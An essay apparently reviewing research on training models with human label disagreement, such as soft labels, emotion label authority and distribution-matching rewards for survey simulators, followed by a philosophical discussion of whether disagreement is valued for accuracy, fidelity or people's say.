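Singh and colleagues argue that when people legitimately disagree, the spread of their answers is the ground truth, not a noisy measurement of a single underlying answer. A classifier gives a probability to every possible answer, so a developer who trains it on one answer per item is training it to output a certainty that nobody has. On this account, soft labels have their known benefits, such as less overfitting, because they are the right target.

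As the opening section described, Singh and colleagues' soft labels raised accuracy on sentence inference and left it about the same on politeness and images. Their models were also more uncertain about the items that divided people. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on the inference data and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the images. The average improvement of 61% that they report is correct, but a correlation of 0.28 is still weak.

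Soft labels seem to improve accuracy most when items are ambiguous. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) collected new human labels for two sets of images, one clear and one ambiguous. Training on soft labels instead of the new majority labels raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points on the ambiguous set and by less on the clear set. Accuracy here means matching the answer most people gave, so training on the full spread of answers made the models better at predicting the majority answer.

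"Ground truth" is too strong a name for the proportions in a typical dataset, though. With about seven raters per item, as in the politeness data, an estimate of a true 70% share will typically be off by about 17 percentage points. Even with 100 raters, it will typically be off by about 5 points.

### The emotion intended and the emotion heard

Sometimes the same item has two rival ground truths. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) studied 6,902 recordings in which Italian speakers acted one of seven emotions. Five listeners then said which emotion they heard in each clip. A model could be designed to predict either the emotion the speaker was supposed to act or what the listeners heard.

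Individual listeners named the emotion the speaker had been told to express 66.4% of the time. The most common answer among five listeners matched it for 79.1% of clips, so the votes served as evidence about a fact, the instruction given to the speaker. All five listeners agreed on 1,792 clips, always on the intended emotion. When the leading emotion had only two of the five votes, without a tie, it was the intended one for 48% of clips.

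Giordano and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of fixed speech models. They scored each classifier by the share of clips it got right, averaged over the seven emotions. The best classifier trained and tested on intended emotions scored 0.825, and the best one trained and tested on the listeners' most common answer scored 0.746. These scores measure success at different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that listeners' labels produce worse models. The most common answer is also an unreliable target when listeners are divided. Models trained on it got about 92% of unanimous clips right, but only 48% of tied ones.

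The results are very different when every model is tested against the same listeners. These figures are averages over nine models for each kind of training, and lower penalties are better.

| Trained on | Score against listeners' most common answer | Divergence from the five votes | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended emotion | 0.739 | 1.67 | 0.27 |
| Listeners' most common answer | 0.731 | 1.22 | 0.24 |
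| All five votes | 0.736 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

The first column barely changes because counting matches doesn't measure how well a model predicts the minority's votes. The other two columns show that only the models trained on all the votes came close to learning how listeners' votes split.

Tied votes show why the match score and the divergence can favor different models. If two listeners hear joy, two hear surprise and one hears fear, the researchers' rule picks the tied emotion that comes first in a fixed list. A model that gives joy and surprise about 40% each describes the listeners almost perfectly, but it counts as wrong if it leans slightly toward the emotion the rule didn't pick. On tied clips, training on all the votes lowered the match score and cut the divergence from 2.12 to 0.67.

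The evidence covers acted speech in one language, with five votes per clip. The labels record the emotion each actor was asked to portray or the one listeners heard, not what the speaker felt. Giordano and colleagues also chose their best models using the test data, which inflates the reported scores. Their practical advice doesn't depend on the exact figures. An archive of performances may want to index the requested emotion, while someone searching for recordings that sound sad needs to know what listeners hear.

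### Rewarding a match and rewarding a spread

Even when the target is settled, the way a developer trains a model can affect its accuracy and its fidelity differently. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, trained a model to simulate survey respondents using OpinionQA, a dataset of questions and answers from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, received up to twelve facts about a respondent, such as age, party and religion, and answered as that person. They trained it on about 169,000 answers to 174 questions, then tested it on other people's answers to the same questions.

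They compared three kinds of training:

- Exact-match reward: the model earns a point when its answer is the one the respondent gave. This is RLVR with a survey response in place of a checked solution.
- Direct fitting: the model learns to reproduce the spread of answers in a group the respondent belongs to, much as a classifier learns from a soft label.
- Combined reward: the model earns the exact-match point, plus the share of people in one of the respondent's groups who gave that answer, minus the share of the time the model has been giving it for that group.

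Accuracy is the share of sampled answers that match the respondent's own. Divergence measures how far the model's spread of answers is from the respondents', averaged over groups, where 0 is a perfect match. The last column is a correlation that measures whether groups differ from the overall population in the same direction in the model as in the survey, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. Each result for a trained model is the average of three runs.

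| Method | Accuracy | Divergence | Group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.399 | 0.169 | 0.218 |
| Exact-match reward | 0.516 | 0.104 | 0.301 |
| Direct fitting | 0.472 | 0.0075 | 0.077 |
| Combined reward | 0.524 | 0.068 | 0.329 |
| Same spread for everyone | 0.464 | 0.0071 | −0.001 |

A model that always answers "yes" when 70% of people do has a divergence of 0.117 on this measure. The exact-match model's 0.104 is close to that, as expected from a reward that always favors the most likely answer.

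Knowing people's demographics doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agree with a statement. A model that maximized exact matches, given only each person's party, would predict that every Democrat agrees and every Republican disagrees. If the parties were equally large, overall agreement would still be 50%, but the gap between them would grow from 20 points to 100. If the figures were 60% and 70% instead, the model would predict that everyone agrees, and the gap would disappear.

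*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse in general to standard reinforcement learning, which pushes a model toward a target that puts all the probability on the highest-reward answer unless something else in the objective favors variety. The paper describes this as minimizing "reverse KL", the usual divergence with the two distributions swapped. The collapse happens because the target contains only one answer, and an exact-match reward creates such a target. If the target is instead a 60/30/10 split, reverse KL is zero when the model reproduces the split exactly and about 0.51 when it gives the top answer 100% of the time. Singh and colleagues are therefore mistaken in blaming reverse KL and saying that, for this split, it is lowest when the model always gives the top answer.

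Direct fitting nearly eliminated the divergence but appeared to lower accuracy by 4.4 points. Some of that drop arose because Ma and colleagues scored sampled answers. A model that samples from a 70/30 split matches people 58% of the time, even if that split is exactly right. Scoring each model's most likely answer as well would show how much worse the fitted model really was at predicting individuals' answers.

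The combined reward did best on accuracy and group differences, but its accuracy lead over exact matching is too small to count as a gain. The three exact-match runs scored between 0.502 and 0.523, and the three combined runs between 0.519 and 0.531. The drop of about a third in divergence is much more reliable because it appeared in every run.

A simplified calculation suggests why the divergence didn't fall further. Suppose 70% of a group say yes, and the model says yes 90% of the time for that group. A yes earns an average of 0.7 for matching people's answers and loses 0.2 because the model says it too often. A no earns 0.3 for matching and gains 0.2 because the model says it too rarely. Both total 0.5, so the reward doesn't push the model from 90% toward 70%. Quadrupling the weight on the frequency adjustment would move the balance to 75%. The actual training rescales the rewards and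 treats ordered answers differently, so its balance will be different, but the two parts of the reward still favor different rates of yes answers.

### A matching total can hide who thinks what

Ma and colleagues included the control in the last row of the table as a warning. It doesn't use demographics and draws every respondent's answer from the same overall distribution, so it has no information about who holds which opinion. Yet it has the lowest divergence in the table, even though divergence is averaged over separate groups.

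The control scores so well because most groups answer most questions roughly as everyone else does, and because the measure penalizes moderate errors only slightly. Estimating 40% when the true figure for a group is 50% adds only about 0.005. The control's weakness shows in the last column, where its correlation is almost exactly zero.

The directly fitted model looks much like the control. Its correlation of 0.077 is well below the untrained model's 0.218, so training on groups' answers seems to have made it worse at telling groups apart. One likely reason is that the training picked one of each respondent's groups at random. A Republican woman from the Midwest might count as a Midwesterner for one question and a woman for the next, so most of her targets would be close to the overall average. However, the fitted model isn't cleanly comparable with the two rewarded models, because it answered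 immediately while they reasoned first, and it started from a different point in training.

The exact-match model reversed a partisan difference on a survey question about whether easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. In the survey, 52% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans answered "a great deal", but the model gave that answer for 46% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans. The combined model gave it for 51% and 25%, so the difference was in the right direction but too small. Ma and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, and the model figures are based on only 33 Democrats and 31 Republicans.

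The problem extends beyond one small model. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model can match a population's overall answers perfectly and still misrepresent the groups in it. The model can give every group the same answers, exaggerate the differences between groups, or produce the right amount of difference but attach it to the wrong groups. The study tested several models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, on four World Values Survey questions about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust. It divided respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, age, education and other characteristics.

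Across 164 combinations of model, question and method of asking, the median score for matching each group's answers was about 0.83 out of 1. The median score for identifying which groups resemble each other was about 0.06. Survey noise may explain part of that low score, since some of these narrowly defined groups could be small. But even the models that matched the survey's amount of variation between groups rarely assigned that variation to the right groups. When da Silva and colleagues trained models on answers from Mexico, the models' answers moved closer to the Mexican average but did not better represent differences among Mexicans.

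Good overall results can also hide poor results for one group. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a survey simulator's agreement with people's answers was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper describes the gap as suggestive because the subgroups were small.

A developer who tries to fix this by making a model's answers differ more between groups can introduce differences that don't exist. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that groups often agree, and that a model that produces a false difference between them is repeating a stereotype. Representing disagreement faithfully therefore includes showing where groups agree.

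How much this matters depends on what the forecast is for. Someone predicting a referendum result needs only the total, so errors that cancel out do no harm. But a health agency deciding which communities to visit about a vaccine needs accurate predictions for each community, and the same errors could lead it to send staff to the wrong places.

### New questions and new topics

A simulator is most useful for questions that nobody has asked yet. Ma and colleagues tested their models on 65 questions from a later wave of the same panel. The model trained with the combined reward still had a lower divergence than the one trained with exact matching (0.088 against 0.103), but its advantage had shrunk from 34.5% to 14.6%. Its correlation for group differences was slightly higher, and its accuracy was marginally lower (0.531 against 0.535).

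Training helped less with individuals' answers on the new questions. The untrained model was already right 51.5% of the time, so even exact matching added only two percentage points. Direct fitting lowered accuracy to 45.9%, although its divergence of 0.031 was the lowest of the three. The control that ignores demographics can't be used on new questions, because it needs the survey results it is supposed to predict.

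The study is also limited to one small model and one American survey. Its combined reward adjusts for one characteristic at a time, so the model could represent young people and Republicans accurately but still misrepresent young Republicans. The targets are unweighted, so they describe the people on Pew's panel rather than the whole country. On the new questions, the combined model was worse than the exact-match model at capturing how each of the four age groups differed from everyone else.

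Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, had more success with direct fitting, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a random split of OpinionQA questions. On questions the model hadn't seen, training reduced the average distance from people's answers from 0.22 to 0.13. Choosing the best temperature for each question gave a distance of 0.11, but this required the true answers. Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time, which nearly always improved its forecasts on the others. Training on politics or COVID-19 particularly helped with questions about trust in institutions. But Jo measured only the overall spread, so the model could have improved in the same way as Ma and colleagues' control.

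After learning to spread its probability over survey options, Jo's model did worse on most of the general-knowledge topics shown, where each question has one correct answer. Another version, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved on general knowledge but began telling jokes without punchlines because it had learned to keep its answers short.

*Sample What You Say* trained a small model on a narrower skill, giving answers in stated proportions, using draws from an urn and countries' answers to opinion questions. Training removed 80% to 92% of the avoidable error on new prompts of these kinds, and 61% to 72% on an unseen task, matching the book preferences of demographic groups. This largely solves the sampling problem that temperature couldn't, but the answers will still misrepresent people if the stated proportions are wrong.

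A researcher can ask a model what percentage of people hold each opinion instead of sampling its answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that these stated percentages are closer in shape to the distribution of human opinion than the probabilities the model assigns to its own answers. Those probabilities show how the model itself would answer, so a researcher who uses them may mistake the model's opinion for its estimate of public opinion.

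### Building a population from individuals

Another approach, used by the best LeWiDi-2025 teams, is to predict each person's label and combine the predictions. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, showed a language model ten examples of a rater's past labels and had it predict that rater's next one. Combining these predictions produced competitive soft labels. Leonardelli and colleagues describe another entry in the same competition that put as many of the rater's earlier answers as possible in the prompt.

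Adding up individual predictions gives an accurate total only if the predictions keep their uncertainty. Suppose a model's only information about 100 people is that each is 70% likely to say yes. Its best guess for each person is yes, so adding up the guesses gives 100 yeses, when about 70 people will say yes. Adding up the probabilities gives 70. The more information the model has about each person, the smaller this error becomes, because the probabilities move toward 0% or 100%, and with perfect information the two totals would be the same.

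Methods that steer a model toward a group's views can have the same flaw. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) put examples of a group's supposed opinions into a model's prompt without asking anyone in the group. An algorithm chose the set of opinions that best predicted one another. These examples worked about as well as real ones. On OpinionQA, the model's accuracy was 81.9% with the algorithm's examples and 81.0% with real ones. At predicting which of two chatbot replies a type of user would prefer, it was 78.7% with the algorithm's examples and 79.2% with real ones.

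On the survey questions, though, the correct answer was the group's most common one, so a model could get full marks by giving the same answer for every Democrat. Results improved for Democrats and Republicans but not for political independents, and in a separate test across countries, results for Brazil got worse.

Demographics may not be the best way to group people. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, inferred short descriptions of raters' values from their past judgements and grouped raters with similar values. These groups predicted people's answers far better than the same number of demographic groups. Sorensen also proposes a method called Spectrum Tuning, because training models to follow instructions can damage distributional pluralism. It trains a model on more than 40 datasets in which the model has to work out from examples what range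 of answers to give. This improved both instruction-following and several forms of pluralism, so developers may be able to build a usable chatbot that also represents people's differences.

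## Whether the reason for valuing disagreement changes the design

A developer might build a model that represents people's differences because this improves its survey forecasts, or because she thinks the model should represent them whether or not its forecasts improve. If both reasons always led to the same design, she wouldn't need to choose between them to design the model.

### Two meanings of "intrinsic value"

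People usually call the second kind of value intrinsic, but the word covers two ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* treats value "in itself" and value "for its own sake" as names for the same thing. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that treating them as the same confuses two distinctions. The first is whether people value something as an end or as a means to something else. The second is whether its value comes from the thing itself, which makes the value intrinsic, or from another source, which makes it extrinsic.

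People can value a memento as an end even though it isn't valuable in itself. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a philosophy blog post, points out that people treasure mementos because of a connection to someone they care about. The owner of a dead friend's watch may have no further purpose in keeping it, so she values it as an end. But its value comes from the connection to her friend, and an identical watch from a shop wouldn't have that value.

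Philosophers disagree about whether an end can get its value from something outside it. Korsgaard contrasts Kant, who thought something could be good as an end because people take an interest in it, with G. E. Moore, who did not. She argues against Moore.

Suppose a developer has three votes from people that a joke isn't funny and three identical votes from a language model. The two sets are worth the same if she values variety of answers in itself, but the model's votes are only copies if she values the votes because people cast them. Xu and colleagues describe label variation as "an intrinsic value in itself", which fits the first reading, but they also call it an embodiment of human pluralism, which fits the second.

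Another question in the blog post is for whose sake something matters. If the developer keeps a rater's vote for her sake, her wishes count too, and she may not want to be a rater at all.

A developer could value disagreement as a way to improve accuracy, value a faithful spread of answers for its own sake, or value giving people a say for its own sake.

### Replacing the people who disagree

Suppose simulated raters, or a single model, were exactly as accurate as a diverse human panel for every group and every kind of question. Many people would like this to be true. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 papers and products that proposed or tested replacing human participants with AI. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale as a benefit, and eight mentioned cost. One paper estimated that a language model was about thirty times cheaper than Amazon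 MTurk workers.

For now, equal accuracy is hypothetical. Agnew and colleagues point out that models invent information, represent minority opinions badly, and repeat the attitudes of the period their training data came from. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built simulated participants from the records of a South Korean public deliberation, and concludes from its results that they should not replace the public in policy decisions. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) is more hopeful, and argues that only rigorous testing can show how well simulations work. That is a fair answer to doubts about accuracy, but it doesn't address what people would lose if the simulations passed every test.

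Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing human participants with simulations conflicts with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding. Part of their argument about representation assumes that models get people's views wrong and that nobody has a good way to correct them, so it wouldn't apply to accurate simulations. Their argument about inclusion still would. Human raters can withhold their data, leave, complain, or report the company to a regulator. Replacing them with simulated raters removes these options, which gives the developer more power even if the simulation predicts every label correctly.

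Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, apply a similar test to voting. They set performance aside and ask what would be missing if AI agents that reliably predicted citizens' preferences represented them in a collective decision. They judge the idea by six values. Three of these are worth having apart from their results:

- citizens' equal standing
- their control over the people who exercise power on their behalf
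- the chance to take part in political life.

The other three are benefits that democracy brings about:

- losers who accept the result
- people who change their minds after dealing with their opponents
- better decisions.

The AI agents do badly on both lists. People don't develop civic virtue by delegating politics to software. An agent trained on someone's past answers also treats her views as fixed, even though an argument with a neighbor might have changed them. And people who lose a vote among AI agents may see little reason to accept the result.

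The second list shows that disagreement can be a means to something other than accuracy. A town might hold a public meeting about a new road, even though the council could predict what everyone would say, because residents who have argued about the route are more likely to put up with it. Lazar and Manuali add that equality and control matter much more when a state uses force than when a company decides how a chatbot should talk.

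Replacing the panel with one impartial model has a similar problem. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that a language model might offer a "view from everywhere", since it has no class, race or childhood but has learned from the writing of people with many identities. He also warns that one moderate answer from such a model can hide that people fall into several camps with incompatible values. Even if the model weighed everyone's interests perfectly, people couldn't see that it was treating them as equals, just as the subjects of Christiano's wise ruler can't see that he is.

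The table shows what each view recommends if a substitute is as accurate as the people it would replace.

| Question | Disagreement as a means to accuracy | A faithful spread as an end | People's say as an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mole malignant? Do antibiotics cure colds? | Use the substitute, and test it against biopsies and trials. | Use the substitute, and let it also estimate what people believe. | Use the substitute, because votes don't decide facts. |
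| Is the sum or the program correct? | Use an automatic check. | Use the check, but let correct methods vary. | Use the check. |
| What is the best chess move or forecast? | Use whatever performs best. | Use it, and model the spread of human answers separately. | Use it, unless it settles something people should decide. |
| Should a platform remove the post? | Use the substitute, and recheck it with members of each group. | Use the substitute if it reproduces each group's answers. | Let users help set the rules, even if no decision changes. |
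| What do people think of a joke or a policy? | Use the substitute, and check it with fresh surveys. | Use the substitute, and check it with fresh surveys. | Use the substitute for research, but don't treat its output as a vote. |

The biggest difference is between the last column and the other two. Only someone who thinks people should have a say has a reason to keep consulting them for its own sake, and that reason applies only when the system makes decisions on their behalf.

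She would also consult them differently. A developer who only wants to check accuracy can show a panel the finished system and record its mistakes. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) treats such feedback as insufficient. It recommends that affected communities help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the behavioral assumptions before anyone builds the simulation. It also recommends giving them a formal opportunity to contest how others interpret the results. Involving communities in these ways might improve the forecasts, but the case for doing so doesn't depend on better forecasts.

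If the developer represents disagreement for the raters' sake, she should find out whether they want her to. Agnew and colleagues accept that some communities may prefer to give up their role in developing AI, but say that developers should ask them.

### The price of fidelity

Another way to test whether the reason matters is to ask how much accuracy a developer would give up for a more faithful spread of answers. A developer who values disagreement only because it improves accuracy should give up none.

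The table gives estimates of how many percentage points of accuracy are lost for every 0.01 reduction in divergence. Ma and colleagues do not report these figures, which are new calculations from the averages in their comparison of the exact-match reward, the combined reward and direct fitting.

| Switch | Change in accuracy (points) | Reduction in divergence | Price per 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions: exact match to combined reward | +0.8 | 0.036 | None |
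| Familiar questions: combined reward to direct fitting | −5.2 | 0.060 | 0.87 |
| New questions: exact match to combined reward | −0.4 | 0.015 | 0.28 |
| New questions: combined reward to direct fitting | −7.2 | 0.057 | 1.26 |

On familiar questions, the combined reward does better than exact matching on both measures, so both kinds of developer should prefer it to exact matching. A developer would choose direct fitting over the combined reward only if she were willing to give up more than about 0.87 points of accuracy for each 0.01 reduction in divergence.

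On new questions, the two reasons could lead to different choices. Exact matching scored 0.4 points higher on accuracy, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would choose it. A developer willing to give up more than 0.28 points of accuracy for each 0.01 improvement in representing disagreement would choose the combined reward. But the 0.4-point lead is too small to establish that exact matching is more accurate, because the scores overlapped across three training runs. Exact matching scored between 53.2% and 53.9%, and the combined reward scored between 52.8% and 53.3%.

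On new questions, the first improvement in fidelity reduces accuracy only a little, but the next reduces it much more. Simple arithmetic suggests one reason. If 70% of a group would answer yes, a model that always answers yes matches 70% of people. If it answers yes 90% of the time, it matches 66%, and its divergence falls from 0.117 to 0.032, a loss of about 0.47 percentage points of accuracy for each 0.01 reduction in divergence. If it answers yes 70% of the time, it matches 58% and the divergence falls to zero, but this last step loses about 2.5 points per 0.01. A developer who places a moderate value on fidelity would therefore stop partway. As with the joke, she could avoid these losses by having the model state the percentage.

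A developer who gives up some accuracy in predicting individuals to represent disagreement faithfully doesn't necessarily value disagreement for its own sake. She might have purely practical reasons. If she is forecasting a referendum, for example, accuracy to her means matching the overall spread of opinion.

Direct fitting would also be an odd choice for someone who cares about the people behind the answers, because it captured differences between groups poorly. A developer who put minimizing divergence above everything else would end up with something like the control that ignores demographics, which had no information about who holds which view.

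Comparing the three methods' accuracy can't show what having a say is worth, because all three learned from the same survey and none gave respondents any more influence. A developer who gives people more influence spends money and time rather than losing accuracy. Ma and colleagues say that matching demographic groups' answers can't replace collecting data from people.

### Keeping dissent in case it is right

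One argument that the reason makes no difference is that a developer who wants only accuracy can't be sure the majority is right, so she should keep dissenting votes anyway. Those votes can be valuable, as they were for the Philadelphia question.

The argument works well for votes a developer already has, since storing them costs almost nothing. Both kinds of developer should therefore keep each rater's votes and, where privacy allows, publish them.

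It works less well when she has to decide which raters to pay. For example, the platform might be able to afford 100 raters for the post that 80% of a small minority but only 20% of all users find abusive. It could recruit a panel that mirrors its users, or it could recruit equal numbers from the minority and from everyone else and then weight their answers to match the user population.

| Panel | Typical error for all users | Typical error for the minority |
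|---|---|---|
| 5 from the minority, 95 others | 3.8 points | 18 points |
| 50 from the minority, 50 others | 5.0 points | 5.7 points |

A developer who needs only the overall figure should choose the panel with five minority members. One who wants to represent each group faithfully should choose the panel with 50, although it makes the overall figure less accurate. Even if both are uncertain about the truth, they choose differently because the first wants to reduce uncertainty about the overall figure and the second wants to reduce uncertainty about each group. A third developer, who wants users to have an equal say, might spend the money on a vote open to everyone, even if the voters were less representative than a random sample.

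Practical goals, as well as the reason for valuing disagreement, could separate the first two. A developer who wants the system to be accurate for minority users has a purely practical reason to recruit 50 of them. She has to decide whose errors count before she can say which panel is more accurate.

The argument from uncertainty also fails when the facts are settled. The shop's final price is 96% of the original, so nobody needs to preserve the 30 wrong answers in case they turn out to be right. A teacher might want to know how common the mistake is, but she could learn that from one survey. Only someone who values the spread of answers in itself has a reason to keep collecting them, and it is hard to see why that person should want to pay for more wrong answers.

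### Publishing the dissent with the answer

Another argument is that a developer can satisfy everyone by having the system give its best answer and report the disagreement separately. Xu and colleagues compare this with a court, which must issue a single binding ruling but can publish the opinions of judges who disagreed. The dissents help hold the court accountable and may influence later cases.

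Many AI systems could give their own best answer and also report what different people think. A chatbot can reject the claim about antibiotics and report how many people believe it. A chess program could play the strongest move and list the moves that people of different strengths would have chosen.

Publishing disagreement may also help people accept decisions they dislike. In interviews for *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants wanted to see how a decision came about and to feel that it was fair even when it went against them. In one version of the process, seeing how people had voted mattered most. But several participants didn't think majority support was reason enough, and one wanted a sentence or two explaining why a proposal had failed. A published dissent should therefore include an explanation as well as a count.

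However, publishing a dissent doesn't change the decision. If the platform leaves the abusive post up and reports that 80% of the minority objected, the minority still has to see it. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring "minority regret", meaning how much worse a system serves a minority than the best system for that group would. If the minority wanted the post removed, even a perfectly written dissent wouldn't reduce its regret over that decision.

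The reason for valuing disagreement can also affect which rule the platform uses to make the decision. Suppose a formula that gives some raters negative weights, like the one Douven used to combine forecasts, predicts outcomes better than a simple vote. A developer who wants only accuracy should use the formula. But a negative weight counts a person's vote against the side they supported, which a town council could hardly justify to its members. Someone who wants everyone to have an equal say would choose the simple vote.

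A developer who sees no value in disagreement for its own sake, and only wants losers to accept the result, could still reasonably give up a little accuracy for a rule that people can check. Lazar and Manuali argue that everyone can understand why a majority vote is legitimate, whereas people can't inspect how a language model turned their opinions into a verdict, and running it again might produce a different one.

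A court already pays all its judges, so publishing a dissent adds little expense, but an AI developer must pay for each additional label. If she can afford 30,000 labels, she could label 30,000 items once each or 10,000 items three times each. With one label per item, she would have no disagreement to report. If labeling more items would make the system more accurate, reporting disagreement means giving up some accuracy, and whether she should do that depends on why she values disagreement.

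Settled facts cause a different problem. Dissenting judges are usually competent people who disagree about a hard question, but the twelve who believe that antibiotics cure colds are mistaken. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend presenting competing views in balance when they are equally justified. When there is a justified consensus, they suggest presenting views in proportion instead, because balance would give outlying views too much prominence. But even a reply that gave 12% of its length to the case for antibiotics could leave someone with a cold unsure whether to take them.

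A developer who cares only about accuracy should have the chatbot say that antibiotics don't work, and mention the twelve only if someone asks what people believe. A developer who values representing the range of opinion for its own sake might want the chatbot to mention them every time, and would have to accept that some readers will trust the correct answer less.
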